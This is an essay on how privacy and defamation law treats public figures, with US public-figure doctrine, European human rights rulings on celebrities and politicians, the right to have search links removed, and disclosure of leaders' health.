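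People who never sought attention can also lose privacy protection if they become newsworthy. In 1975 Oliver Sipple, a former marine, grabbed the arm of a woman who was trying to shoot President Ford. Newspapers then reported that he was gay, which his family didn't know. He sued, and in 1984 a California appeals court ruled against him, holding that many people already knew he was gay and that the story was newsworthy, partly because it challenged the stereotype that gay men were timid.

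The test has a limit. Under the commentary on section 652D, even an actress may keep some intimate details to herself, such as her sexual relations. In 2016 a Florida jury awarded $140 million to the famous wrestler Hulk Hogan after the website Gawker published part of a video of him having sex. The two sides settled for $31 million, so no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

This limit is older than the test. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the article that did most to start American privacy law, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that a person's privacy shrinks as their public role grows. They thought it wrong to publish that a shy private man had a speech impediment or couldn't spell, but acceptable to publish the same about someone running for Congress. They added, however, that "some things all men alike are entitled to keep from popular curiosity", whether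 or not they are in public life.

### Kai Spears and The New York Times

A recent libel case depended partly on whether a college athlete was a public figure. In March 2023 the New York Times reported that Kai Spears, a first-year basketball player at the University of Alabama, had been in a car at the scene of a shooting that killed a young woman that January. He had actually been several blocks away, walking back to his dormitory. The newspaper took 79 days to correct the story, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* (2026), and by then he had sued.

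On 20 August 2026 a federal jury in Alabama awarded $9.25 million to a college basketball player whom the New York Times had wrongly named in a story. It was the newspaper's first defamation defeat in an American court in more than 50 years. Fortune's *New York Times correction over a college basketball player wrongly named* (2026) reports that the Times called the story an "honest mistake". On 31 August Judge Annemarie Carney Axon cut the total to $4.75 million because she thought the punitive damages were too high.

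Axon treated Spears as a private person, so under Alabama law he needed to prove only negligence. Accounts differ on how his status was decided. Kennedy (2026), in *Public figures, private figures and why the difference matters*, quotes a reporter at the trial who said both sides had agreed beforehand that he was a private person, because he was then a walk-on, a player without an athletic scholarship. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Lessons From Kai Spears v. The New York Times Co*, says instead that the Times argued he was a public figure and that Axon rejected the argument.

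His private status mattered for liability, but $7.5 million of the original $9.25 million award was punitive damages, which the jury could award only by finding actual malice. The other $1.75 million was compensation. According to Mondaq, the reporter never spoke to the person his information came from, Spears's father denied the story before publication, and the reporter didn't get the senior approval that the newspaper's own rules required. The reporter testified that he had followed the newspaper's policies.

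If an appeals court finds the evidence of actual malice too weak, Spears could still keep his compensation as a private person, but he would lose that too if the court decided he was a public figure. Sarah Palin, the former vice-presidential candidate, had to prove actual malice after the New York Times wrongly linked her to a mass shooting in a 2017 editorial, which it corrected the next day. JURIST's *US jury finds New York Times not liable for libel* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a jury found against her for the second time.

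### Answering back today

When the Court decided *Gertz*, a person who wanted to answer a newspaper story usually needed an editor or broadcaster to run the reply. Today almost anyone can post a reply within minutes, which weakens the first reason for giving private people more protection.

Being able to reply doesn't guarantee an audience, though, and the *Gertz* justices conceded in a footnote that the truth rarely catches up with a lie. Spears had more help than most private people would, since his father, his lawyer and the university's athletic director all told the Times that its story was wrong. The newspaper stood by the story, and opposing fans called him a murderer. By contrast, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who sued CNN over its coverage of his remarks, had appeared on the network twice in the days after the broadcasts to explain himself, according to CNN.

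Social media is a bigger problem for the second reason. A stranger's video can make someone famous for a week without their choosing it, so involuntary fame may no longer be so rare. If courts treated every viral clip as a public controversy, its subject would lose protection without having accepted any public role. Courts have grounds to refuse, because under *Gertz* and *Firestone* a publisher cannot turn someone into a public figure just by drawing attention to them.

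College athletes are a harder case. They can now earn money from their names and images, and some build a following online, so they have chosen some publicity. But a star with a national sponsor has a much better chance of being heard than a substitute on the same team. *The Gist of It* (McCann and Chavez-Salinas, 2026) warns that broad findings of public-figure status leave obscure athletes with less protection and little means of replying, and urges courts to take a narrower approach. Courts would follow the reasoning in *Gertz* more closely if they considered each athlete's prominence, and whether the story concerns it, instead of treating a whole team alike.

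### Should the Court abandon the test?

Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Supreme Court to reconsider the actual-malice standard. His latest chance was Dershowitz's $300 million suit over CNN's coverage of remarks Dershowitz made while defending Donald Trump in the 2020 impeachment trial. Dershowitz said the network distorted a comment by broadcasting only part of it. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the evidence pointed to the reporters' "sincere—if mistaken or even overwrought—belief" in what they said, the ABA Journal reports.

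On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Alan Dershowitz's appeal. Thomas (2026) dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Thomas argued that the actual malice standard has no basis in the Constitution's text, history or structure, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims than other people. That would reverse the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows, at least for reputation.

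Thomas has also complained that the test is too hard to pass. In an earlier dissent, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he borrowed another justice's description of it as "almost impossible". In that case, a Christian ministry called Coral Ridge lost its suit over being listed as a hate group.

Defenders answer the historical argument with the Sedition Act of 1798, under which the federal government prosecuted its critics. *Sullivan* relied on the widespread belief that the Act had violated the First Amendment. In 1967 Harlan wrote that libel suits by officials come close to prosecutions for criticising the government. This is a good reply for suits by police commissioners and presidents, but a weaker one for suits by football coaches and celebrities, which don't punish anyone for criticising the government.

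The practical defence covers more people. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026), a strongly partisan post, argues that the standard stops powerful people from burying their critics in expensive lawsuits. It also says the journalist David Enrich found errors in a study Gorsuch relied on when he criticised the standard. Calling actual malice "almost impossible" to prove is also an exaggeration. Gertz's second jury and Spears's jury both found it, and Senator Barry Goldwater won under the same test against a magazine that had questioned his sanity.

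The Court gave no reasons for refusing the case, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the justices think of *Sullivan*. It takes four votes to hear a case, and justices may vote against hearing one because they support the existing rule or because they are waiting for a better case. *Sullivan* remains the law, and lower courts still apply it.

Two of Trump's suits produced different results in the autumn of 2026. He sued The Wall Street Journal for $10 billion over a report that he sent a lewd birthday card to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he denies. On 31 October a federal judge in Miami dismissed the suit because Trump had not adequately alleged actual malice, and Trump has appealed, according to TheWrap's *Trump Appeals Judge's Dismissal of $10 Billion Wall Street Journal Defamation Suit* (2026). On 10 November another Florida judge let his claim against the BBC continue.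 The BBC had joined words from parts of a speech almost an hour apart, making Trump seem to tell the crowd to march on the Capitol and fight.

The difference makes sense under the test. Somebody at the BBC must have known that the two passages didn't belong together, whereas Trump had to explain why the Journal's reporters would have doubted their own story. The BBC ruling is only preliminary, since the judge had to assume that Trump's allegations were true. The BBC is appealing, arguing that the Florida court has no jurisdiction over a programme shown only in Britain, according to The Daily Beast's *BBC Fights Back After 'Surprise' Decision in $5B Trump Lawsuit*.

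Dershowitz had also offered the Court the narrower option of dropping the actual malice test only for public figures who are private citizens. Presidents would still have to prove actual malice, but film stars and coaches wouldn't. Neither would a billionaire who owned a social network and paid for election campaigns, although he might have more influence over public affairs than most members of Congress.

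## How do European courts weigh the privacy of prominent people?

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treats prominence as one consideration among several, whereas American judges first decide which category a person belongs to, and that category largely determines what the person must prove. The Strasbourg court hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU court that decided the Lithuanian case.

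Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, which the Strasbourg judges take to include reputation and control over one's own picture. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The two rights carry equal weight, so in principle the result in Strasbourg should be the same whether a celebrity who failed to stop a magazine in the national courts complains under article 8 or a magazine that lost there complains under article 10. If the national judges have already weighed both rights by the Strasbourg criteria, the Strasbourg judges need strong reasons to overrule them.

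### Princess Caroline's shopping

In *Case of Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered photographs of Princess Caroline, the eldest daughter of Prince Rainier III of Monaco, that German magazines had printed between 1993 and 1997. They showed her shopping, cycling, skiing and leaving her house in Paris. One blurred series, probably taken from a house several hundred metres away, showed her tripping at a beach club.

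German courts classed Princess Caroline of Monaco as a figure of contemporary society "par excellence", someone who attracts attention all the time and not just over one event. Such a person had to accept being photographed in public unless she could prove that she had withdrawn to a secluded place. Germany's Constitutional Court defended this rule by arguing that many people treat celebrities as role models, so the public may want to judge whether a celebrity's ordinary behaviour matches the official image.

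The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Germany had failed to protect the privacy of Princess Caroline of Monaco. The judges made a "fundamental distinction" between facts that can contribute to democratic debate, such as how politicians carry out their functions, and details of the private life of someone with no official functions. Caroline ran charitable foundations and represented her family at events, but she did no work for the state of Monaco. The judges thought the German legal category for public figures might suit politicians in office, but they would not accept it for a woman who interested the public only because of her family.

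Under this reasoning, people must accept more exposure the more power they have, and their power is judged by the office they hold. Two of the seven judges agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. Ireneu Cabral Barreto thought Caroline was plainly a public figure, a term he defined to include people with a role in business, the arts or sport. He would have allowed the photographs of her shopping but not those of her riding or playing tennis. Boštjan Zupančič preferred to ask whether she could reasonably expect privacy in each situation, which would make her status matter much less. Their doubts matter more for people with influence but no office, such as media owners, than for Caroline.

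### The list of criteria

On 7 February 2012 the Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the court's most important cases, decided two German complaints in judgments that together list seven considerations for judges to weigh. Caroline and her husband brought one of the complaints. The publisher Axel Springer brought the other because German courts had stopped its newspaper *Bild* from reporting that police had arrested a television actor for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival.

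| What the judges weigh | How it applied to the actor |
|---|---|
| Whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest | To a degree, because the public has an interest in criminal proceedings |
| How well known the person is, and what the report is about | He played a police superintendent in a popular series, and the report was about his arrest |
| How the person has behaved towards the press | He had talked about his private life in interviews |
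| How the publisher got the information, and whether it is true | A prosecutor had confirmed it, and nobody disputed it |
| The content, form and consequences of the publication | It contained no insults, and nobody showed that it did him serious harm |
| The circumstances in which any photographs were taken | Not in dispute, because the publisher had accepted a ban on the pictures |
| How severe the penalty was | Light, but enough to discourage reporting |

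Axel Springer won by 12 votes to 5. The actor's fame counted against him, as did his interviews and his television role. An equally famous person who had never spoken to reporters would have had a stronger case, although the judges also said that past cooperation with the press does not remove all protection.

In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Caroline and her husband. After the 2004 judgment, German judges had stopped relying on the "par excellence" label alone and begun asking what each report told the public. They considered three photographs of the couple on skiing holidays. They allowed one from 2002, which accompanied an article about Prince Rainier's poor health and which of his children were looking after him, and banned the other two, which they thought merely entertained readers.

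The Grand Chamber accepted this. Rainier was a reigning head of state, so his illness was a matter of general interest, and the picture illustrated how his children combined caring for him with their own lives. It showed Caroline and her husband in the middle of a street, and they had offered the German courts no evidence that the photographer had used underhand methods. The judges also held that the couple were public figures whether or not Caroline had official functions, although the court had called her a "private" individual eight years earlier.

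### A chancellor's next job

As German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder supported a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. In May 2005 his party lost a regional election badly, and he announced that he would bring the national election forward. He lost power and left office on 22 November. On 9 December the pipeline consortium, controlled by the Russian company Gazprom, announced that he would chair its supervisory board.

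Three days later *Bild* demanded on its front page that Schröder reveal his "Russian salary". It quoted Carl-Ludwig Thiele, an opposition member of parliament, who asked whether Schröder had wanted to leave office because he had been offered lucrative positions. Schröder got an injunction against that passage. The German judges accepted that the subject was in the public interest, but held that *Bild* had given only one side and had not asked Schröder for his account.

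In *Case of Axel Springer AG v. Germany (No. 2)* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that an injunction against one passage of a *Bild* article about former chancellor Schröder violated article 10. Almost every criterion favoured the newspaper. The article was about Schröder's conduct in office and the job he took straight afterwards, not his private life. Thiele had really said the words quoted, and they were questions about motive, which are hard to prove or disprove. A *Bild* reporter had contacted the government's deputy spokesperson three times. Although the ban covered only one passage, the judges thought even that could discourage reporting. They also held that a former chancellor must show "a much greater degree of tolerance" than a private citizen.

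Schröder and Caroline were both famous, so fame can't explain why the judges treated Caroline in 2004 so differently from Schröder in 2014. Schröder had used public power in a way that might have benefited him, and readers could only judge that if somebody raised it. Caroline's shopping had no connection to public power. The photograph from St Moritz fell in between, because the power belonged to her father.

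The judgment did not oblige Schröder to reveal his salary. *Bild* could print its demand, but he could refuse to answer it.

### Prince Albert's son

In May 2005, a month after Caroline's brother Albert succeeded their father, *Paris Match* published an interview with Nicole Coste, who said that Albert was the father of her son, along with photographs of Albert holding the boy. French courts ordered the magazine to pay €50,000 in damages and print a statement about the judgment. They reasoned that the child's birth was a private matter because he could not inherit the throne.

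In *Couderc and Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France*, the Grand Chamber unanimously disagreed with the ruling against Paris Match, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *A court ruling against Paris Match for publishing information about Prince Albert* (2015). The law firm Gherson explains that the existence of Albert's son was not only a private matter, because Albert had inherited his position as head of state. The judges noted that the son could still affect the succession if his parents married, however unlikely that was. They also thought that the way a ruler treats his child may reveal how he approaches his responsibilities.

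The judges accepted that many details of the relationship in the interview had no direct link to any public debate, but they assessed the article as a whole. This approach is more generous to publishers than that of the EU judges in the Lithuanian case, who went through the declaration entry by entry.

The story of the relationship also belonged to Coste, and Voorhoof (2015), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, concentrates on a woman's right to tell such a story as part of her own identity. Putting Albert's privacy first would have silenced Coste, who was much less powerful than he was and wanted him to recognise their son publicly. When two people share a secret, a rule that protects everyone's secrets equally can favour the more powerful of them.

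### Britain

British judges apply the same two articles through the Human Rights Act 1998. They ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as Zupančič wanted, and if so, whether freedom of expression outweighs it. In *Campbell v. MGN* (2004), the *Daily Mirror* had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous. She had publicly denied taking drugs, so she conceded that the newspaper could correct her. But the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the newspaper should not have published details of her treatment and a photograph of her outside a meeting. In *Bloomberg v. ZXC* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until police charge them. The claimant ran a division of a large company, and the judges treated his position as relevant but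 not decisive.

The Strasbourg court has since ruled on a complaint by another British businessman, the retailer Philip Green. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped *The Daily Telegraph* from publishing allegations of misconduct against him, which he denied. Two days later Peter Hain, a member of the House of Lords, named him in Parliament, where members can't be sued for what they say. Green complained that British law had no safeguard against this. In April 2025 the court found no violation of article 8 and left it to Parliament to decide what controls it needed. The judgment doesn't alter the criteria, but it lets a legislator sometimes end a dispute before any court has finished weighing it. The Grand Chamber did adapt the criteria for old articles in online archives, in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023).

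### How predictable is "general interest"?

The Strasbourg judges say that the meaning of "general interest" depends on the circumstances, which gives editors limited help in deciding what to print. The judges have accepted that reports on sport and performing artists can qualify, but not reports on a president's rumoured marriage problems or a famous singer's money troubles. They also accepted that the start of a Finnish prime minister's love affair could be of public interest, because it raised questions about his honesty and judgement. In 2013 Princess Caroline of Monaco lost a third case, over a holiday photograph printed with an article about celebrities who let out their holiday homes.

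In the 2012 case, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband argued that a magazine could justify any picture by adding a few sentences about a sick relative. The judges answered that articles serving only as a pretext for a photograph already had no protection under German law, and that the couple could sue again if a magazine published one. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because the article beside one of the two banned photographs also mentioned that her father, Prince Rainier, was seriously ill. Whether a picture was lawful therefore depended on how much attention the accompanying text gave his illness.

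In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights criticised the German rules partly because people could not tell in advance when they were in a protected sphere. The court's replacement test has the same fault, and Sjøvoll (2012), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, called the result an "unclear clarification".

The instruction to respect national judges' decisions hasn't made outcomes much easier to predict. On the same day in 2012, the Grand Chamber accepted the German courts' balancing in Caroline's case but rejected it in the actor's. The five dissenters in the actor's case thought the German courts had weighed the right factors and that the majority was simply redoing their work.

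Defenders of the test can argue that fixed categories like those in *Gertz* are predictable because they treat very different people alike. Judges who weigh each report can distinguish a chancellor's dealings with Gazprom from a princess's trip to the market, and national courts can develop more detailed precedents than a court serving 46 countries.

That reply is convincing for officials, because a report on how someone used public office usually meets the most important criteria together. It is less convincing for relatives and celebrities. Whether a picture of them can be published may depend on a paragraph an editor put beside it, and they may need years of litigation to find out whether that paragraph was enough to justify publication.

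## Does a person regain privacy after leaving public life?

Gerhard Schröder had been out of office for 20 days when *Bild* demanded to know his Russian salary, and the European Court of Human Rights still expected him to tolerate more scrutiny than a private citizen. That seems fair, because the newspaper was asking about his conduct as chancellor. But if people lose privacy because they hold power, they should regain it at some point after they lose that power. American courts have mostly refused to set a time after which the events that made someone prominent become private again. European courts ask whether the public still needs the information, and sometimes decide that it doesn't.

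### People who tried to disappear

William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy, lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at 11 and graduated from Harvard at 16. He came to hate fame and study, worked as a clerk and tried to hide who he was. In August 1937 The New Yorker described his untidy rented room in Boston, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers, and he sued for invasion of privacy.

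In *Sidis v. FR Pub. Corporation* (1940), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called a magazine article about William James Sidis, a former child prodigy, "a ruthless exposure of a once public character" but ruled for the magazine. Nobody claimed in the appeal that the facts were wrong. The judges thought readers could reasonably want to know whether Sidis had fulfilled his early promise. On that reasoning, he could never have regained his privacy by living quietly, because the public's interest was in how his life had turned out.

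The judges admitted that the article failed the test Warren and Brandeis had proposed in 1890. The judges summarised that test as requiring office-holders to give up some privacy "as the price of the powers they attain". Sidis had attained no powers and had been a child when he became famous. The judges still allowed some scrutiny of any public figure's private life, unless it revealed details so intimate that they would outrage the community's sense of decency.

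California's courts gave more protection to people who wanted to start again. Gabrielle Darley had worked as a prostitute and had been acquitted of murder. Quimbee's *Melvin v. Reid*, a case summary for law students, recounts that she began to change her life in 1918, married and became a respectable member of society. In 1925 film-makers released *The Red Kimono*, which told her story under her real name. A California appeals court let her sue in 1931, holding that the film-makers could use facts from the trial record but had no need to attach her name to them.

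In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest* (1971), California's highest court applied a similar idea to a magazine article revealing that a man had hijacked a truck 11 years earlier. He said that his friends and his 11-year-old daughter first learned of the crime from the article and then abandoned him. The judges thought that an old crime could remain newsworthy but that the offender's name usually did not. They wanted all but the most infamous offenders to have a chance at a new life.

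### Old crimes in public records

Steve Gates relied on *Briscoe* when he sued over a television documentary broadcast in 2001. He had worked for a car dealer who arranged the murder of a salesman in 1988, and in 1992 he pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact. After prison he lived quietly for years, and a court gave him a certificate of rehabilitation.

In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the Supreme Court of California ruled against Gates and overruled part of *Briscoe*. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1975 that states may not punish anyone for publishing true information from public court records. Gates argued that this ruling and later ones concerned recent events. The California judges replied that the U.S. Supreme Court had never made protection depend on the age of a record. They also thought that the state's interest in helping former convicts stay anonymous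 was too weak to justify an exception.

*Gates* leaves some room for privacy because it covers only facts from public court records. The judges quoted the *Restatement*, which distinguishes publicising an old record from "the pointing out of the present location and identity of the individual". Under its comment on lapse of time, the passage of years doesn't by itself end the public's interest, but courts should consider it when someone has returned to an ordinary life. A documentary may name Gates as an accessory to murder, but a broadcaster that also revealed his home address would take a greater legal risk. Under this approach, the New Yorker's description of Sidis's room would be harder to defend than its account of his Harvard years.

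Gates told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that Discovery Channel had stopped showing the episode after he sued.

### Does public-figure status expire?

These privacy suits concerned true stories. In libel cases, another question is whether a former public figure must still prove actual malice.

Ilya Wolston ignored a summons in 1958 to testify before a grand jury investigating Soviet spies. He pleaded guilty to contempt of court, appeared in 15 newspaper stories over six weeks and then mostly returned to private life. In 1974 a book published by Reader's Digest listed him as a Soviet agent, although no grand jury had charged him with espionage. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that he had never been a public figure, because the government had pursued him and he had not tried to influence any public debate. The Court therefore did not decide whether a public figure can become a private person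 again with time.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, would have ruled that 16 years were enough to end any public-figure status Wolston had. He applied the two reasons *Gertz* gave for protecting public figures less than private people. Wolston could have answered a spying charge in the newspapers in 1958, but reporters would hardly have listened in 1974. Any risk of publicity he accepted by ignoring the summons had also faded while he tried to regain his anonymity. Blackmun added that historians, unlike reporters on a deadline, have time to check their facts. Justice William Brennan disagreed because he thought Soviet espionage was still a proper subject for debate.

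Two years later a lower court faced the question in a much better-known case. In 1931 Victoria Price accused nine black youths, later known as the Scottsboro boys, of raping her and another white woman on a train in Alabama. All-white juries convicted several of them. The other woman withdrew her accusation, and Judge James Horton set aside one conviction because he didn't believe Price. More than 40 years later NBC broadcast a film that portrayed Price as a liar. She sued under her married name, Street, and argued that decades of obscurity had made her a private person again.

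The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Street v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981) that a public figure in a controversy remains one in later discussion of that controversy. The judges reasoned that if reporters need freedom to make honest mistakes when they cover events, historians need it when they write about those events later. In response to Blackmun's point about deadlines, they said that time may make a story harder to check, because witnesses forget and sources disappear.

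The judges were less convincing when they wrote that forgotten public figures can still reach the media. NBC had told its viewers that Price was dead, and removed the line from the next broadcast only after she contacted the network and sued. Their stronger reason was that the trials had helped change the law on defence lawyers and jury selection, so Americans still had reason to argue about what happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear her appeal, but the two sides settled first.

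Under *Street*, a former public figure has to prove actual malice only for stories about the old controversy. Another appeals court had suggested in 1980 that the passage of time might narrow the subjects on which someone remains a public figure.

These American decisions only weakly support the scaling principle, because none of the plaintiffs had held public office. Price came closest to exercising power, since her testimony helped put young men on death row. Sidis had only been famous, and Gates had worked for a powerful boss. The courts protected publishers because readers might want to know the information or because it was in the public record, whether or not the person had ever had power over anyone.

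### The right to have links removed

European law gives less protection to public access to old information. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained in 2010 that a Google search for his name produced two newspaper notices from 1998 announcing a forced sale of his property to pay social security debts, which he had since settled.

In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to remove links to pages about them from the results for their name. The company must comply if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", even if it is true and a newspaper published it lawfully. The newspaper can keep the page online, and readers can still find it with other search terms.

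The judges made an exception for cases where the public has a stronger interest in finding the information, for example because of the person's role in public life. The test therefore includes the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows, although the judges did not say how long a past role counts. Google decides first, and anyone whose request it refuses can complain to a data protection authority or a court.

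By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering about 6.8 million links, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had removed 51.3% of the links on which it had reached a decision, up from 43.4% seven years earlier (Fortune, 2018). Government officials and politicians have made 24,034 requests since January 2016, less than 2% of the total.

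These figures don't show how often politicians succeed, but Google publishes anonymous examples that give some idea of its reasoning:

| Who asked | What the links were about | Google's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A politician in Bulgaria | Allegedly illegal professional practice, and the politician's sexual orientation | Kept all 11, because of the politician's current public role |
| Someone in Belgium | Their part in important historical events in a South American country | Kept all four, because of the events and the person's involvement |
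| A former student in Austria | Banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity invitation, and a prosecution later dropped | Removed all 12, because the person was a student with no political activity |
| A family in Croatia | Their living conditions in 2003 | Removed the link, because of the time passed and the lack of public interest |

Google's reason in the Bulgarian case would no longer apply if the politician retired, although the public might still have an interest in the alleged misconduct. The politician had already revealed their sexual orientation in a book. The Belgian decision rests on what the person did, so retirement would not affect it.

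In *GC and Others* (2019), one of the four French people in the case had asked Google to remove a link to a video that mocked her relationship with a mayor whose office she had run. By the time Google refused, she had left that job and wasn't standing for election. The EU judges held that search engines must weigh a person's public role, the time that has passed and the public's interest at the time of the request, and left the individual cases to the French courts. They added that if Google keeps links about criminal proceedings, it must arrange the results so that people see the current legal position first. If a prosecution ended without a conviction, for example, the original accusation shouldn't be at the top of the page.

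### Changing the archive itself

Removing a name from an old article goes further than removing a link, because it changes the record. The Strasbourg court considered this separately in *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018), in which two men who had served prison sentences for murdering a well-known actor wanted news organisations to remove their names from online archives. The judges unanimously accepted the German courts' refusal to order this. They valued the public's ability to research past events, and noted that the men had approached the press themselves when they tried to have their case reopened.

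*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) went the other way. In 1994 the newspaper Le Soir had named a doctor who caused a fatal car accident, and in 2008 it put its archive online. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name in the online article with the letter X. The Grand Chamber accepted this by 12 votes to 5. It adapted its usual balancing test to archives by listing seven considerations:

- what kind of information the archive contains
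- how long ago the events and the publication took place
- whether the information is still of interest
- how well known the person is, and how they have behaved since
- how much harm the online article does them
- how easily people can find it
- how the remedy would affect press freedom

The doctor had never been a public figure, the accident had no lasting importance, and the print archive still contained his name. Most of these points would count against a former minister who wanted a newspaper to remove his name from a report on a contract he had awarded. One objection to the ruling is that delisting would have protected the doctor from casual searches without changing the article.

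### Was it public, or is it still needed?

Costeja González and Gates both wanted people to forget information that the state had made public. Costeja González won because, under EU data protection law, keeping or displaying personal information can become unlawful once the purpose for doing so has gone. Gates lost because American law starts from the freedom to publish, and the information was already public. Their remedies also differed, since Gates wanted damages from a broadcaster, whereas Costeja González could win without the newspaper removing its page.

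The European test fits the scaling principle better because it allows a retired official to be treated differently from a retired prodigy. Its drawback is that somebody, usually a company with no special knowledge of the person's career, has to decide what the public needs. The American rule is easier for publishers to follow but exposes people who never had power.

For officials, the European question separates evidence of how they used power from information that mattered only while they held it. If a minister gave a mining licence to a friend, people can still use the record after he retires to judge his party, investigate the friend and change how the ministry awards licences. His mortgage mattered mainly because the lender might have influenced his decisions, and that risk ends once he has no official decisions to make.

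The same kind of financial disclosure can stay relevant or lose its value after an official leaves office, depending on what the official did. If a Commerce Secretary with $200,000 of Nvidia shares eased export rules for the company's chips, her report remains evidence about that decision after she leaves. If nothing she did affected the company, the entry has little further value. Leaving office also doesn't always end a person's power, which is one reason banks keep checking former politicians.

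### How long governments keep the reports

Disclosure laws don't try to sort reports entry by entry. They set periods instead, and the periods differ even within one country.

| Who filed | How long the report stays public |
|---|---|
| Most American executive branch officials | Six years after the agency receives it |
| Members of Congress | Until six years after they leave |
| Unsuccessful nominees and candidates for federal office | Until one year after they stop being considered |
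| French ministers | Online until they leave office |

An executive-branch official's disclosure report is kept for six years after filing, unless an investigation needs it for longer. If she serves for 12 years, her first report will usually be gone about halfway through her service, and a reporter who wants to compare her wealth at the beginning and end must have requested that report before then. The rule for Congress makes this comparison easier, because all of a member's reports stay available until six years after the member leaves.

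Under the French rule, publication is mainly a safeguard against present conflicts, but ministers must also file a final declaration of assets, which inspectors can compare with the first. American executive branch officials file a last public report within 30 days of leaving. Both countries therefore collect some evidence about an official's time in power after it ends.

Keeping disclosure reports for six years gives most prosecutors enough time, since the time limit for most federal crimes is five years, but six years is short for historians. Newspapers keep their own copies of presidents' reports, but few people copy the report of an ordinary senior executive, so destroying the government's copy probably protects her privacy much more than a president's.

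## Must presidents and prime ministers disclose their health?

American presidents must report the mortgage on their home and any share purchase above $1,000, but they may keep a stroke or cancer private. Axios' *What health information presidents are required to disclose* (2025) notes that no law requires them to release health records and that there is no agreed definition of "fit for office". French ministers must publish their bank balances, but no French law requires the president to publish a medical report. British prime ministers have no such duty either, so in all three countries the holder of the most powerful office has the same medical privacy as an ordinary employee.

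A leader's doctor can't disclose the leader's health information without consent. When Donald Trump was in hospital with COVID-19 in October 2020, his physician cited the federal health privacy act (HIPAA) in refusing to give the results of Trump's lung scans, according to KFF Health News' *Does the Federal Health Information Privacy Law Protect President Trump?*. Lawyers told the Associated Press (2020) that HIPAA may not cover White House physicians, because it applies to those who bill insurers, but that a president has the same right as anyone else to control personal medical information.

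The Philippines is an exception. Its 1987 constitution says that if the president is seriously ill, "the public shall be informed of the state of his health". According to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, it also guarantees that the military chief and the ministers for security and foreign affairs can see the president during the illness. In 2020 the lawyer Dino de Leon asked the Supreme Court to make President Rodrigo Duterte disclose his condition, but the court dismissed the case. Gatmaytan argues in *The President's Health* that the president's office must inform the public and can choose only how to do so. But if the court won't enforce this duty, the president in effect decides whether an illness is serious.

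Americans want to know about their leaders' health but have been reluctant to require disclosure. *How much do presidents and candidates need to tell the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 96% called a president's health important, yet 61% said presidents should be able to keep their records private like everyone else. *How much should voters know about lawmakers' health?* (Bullis, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Ipsos poll, most people said the public gets too little information about lawmakers' health. The pollsters asked different questions, so the results don't prove that opinion has changed.

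### Four hidden illnesses

In October 1919 Woodrow Wilson had a stroke that paralysed his left side. His doctor and his wife, Edith, let the public believe that he was suffering from exhaustion, and Edith decided which papers reached him. When Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, called the Cabinet together without him, Wilson made Lansing resign. The Senate twice rejected the Treaty of Versailles during his illness, partly because he refused to compromise, and historians still argue about how far the stroke explains his refusal. He stayed in office until March 1921.

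John F. Kennedy had Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too few hormones. VOA reports that he took drugs regularly for it and for back pain before his election. During the 1960 campaign, his aides denied that he had the classic form of the disease, and he won very narrowly. The historian Robert Dallek, who read his medical records in 2002, found that he had been much sicker than the public knew but concluded that his illnesses had not impaired his decisions as president.

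Georges Pompidou had a rare blood cancer while he was president of France. Officials blamed his absences on influenza, and many voters didn't know how ill he was until he died in office in April 1974. France had to hold an early election, and later candidates promised to be more open about their health.

The French president François Mitterrand promised to issue a health bulletin every six months. In November 1981, six months after his election, doctors found that he had prostate cancer. He told them to keep it secret, and his physician, Claude Gubler, signed bulletins that left it out. The government officially told the public in 1992, four years after Mitterrand had won a second term. His voluntary bulletins were worse than no bulletins, because they reassured voters who could not check them.

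At least 14 of the 20 presidents before Trump had a significant health complication in office, and some hid its full extent, according to an analysis by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School reported in Fortune (2018). This count doesn't measure how often illness affected their decisions. Kennedy's illness may have made little difference, while Wilson could barely work for months.

### Mitterrand's doctor

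Mitterrand left office in May 1995 and died on 8 January 1996. Nine days later Éditions Plon published *Le Grand Secret*, in which Gubler and a journalist described Mitterrand's cancer and how it had been hidden. According to Sahuc's *L'homme du jour Claude Gubler* (2004), Gubler claimed that Mitterrand could no longer do the job by late 1994.

The book sold 40,000 copies in a day before a Paris judge stopped its distribution at the request of Mitterrand's widow and children. A criminal court gave Gubler a suspended four-month sentence for breaching medical confidentiality. In October 1996 a civil court awarded the family 340,000 francs in damages and kept the ban in place with no time limit.

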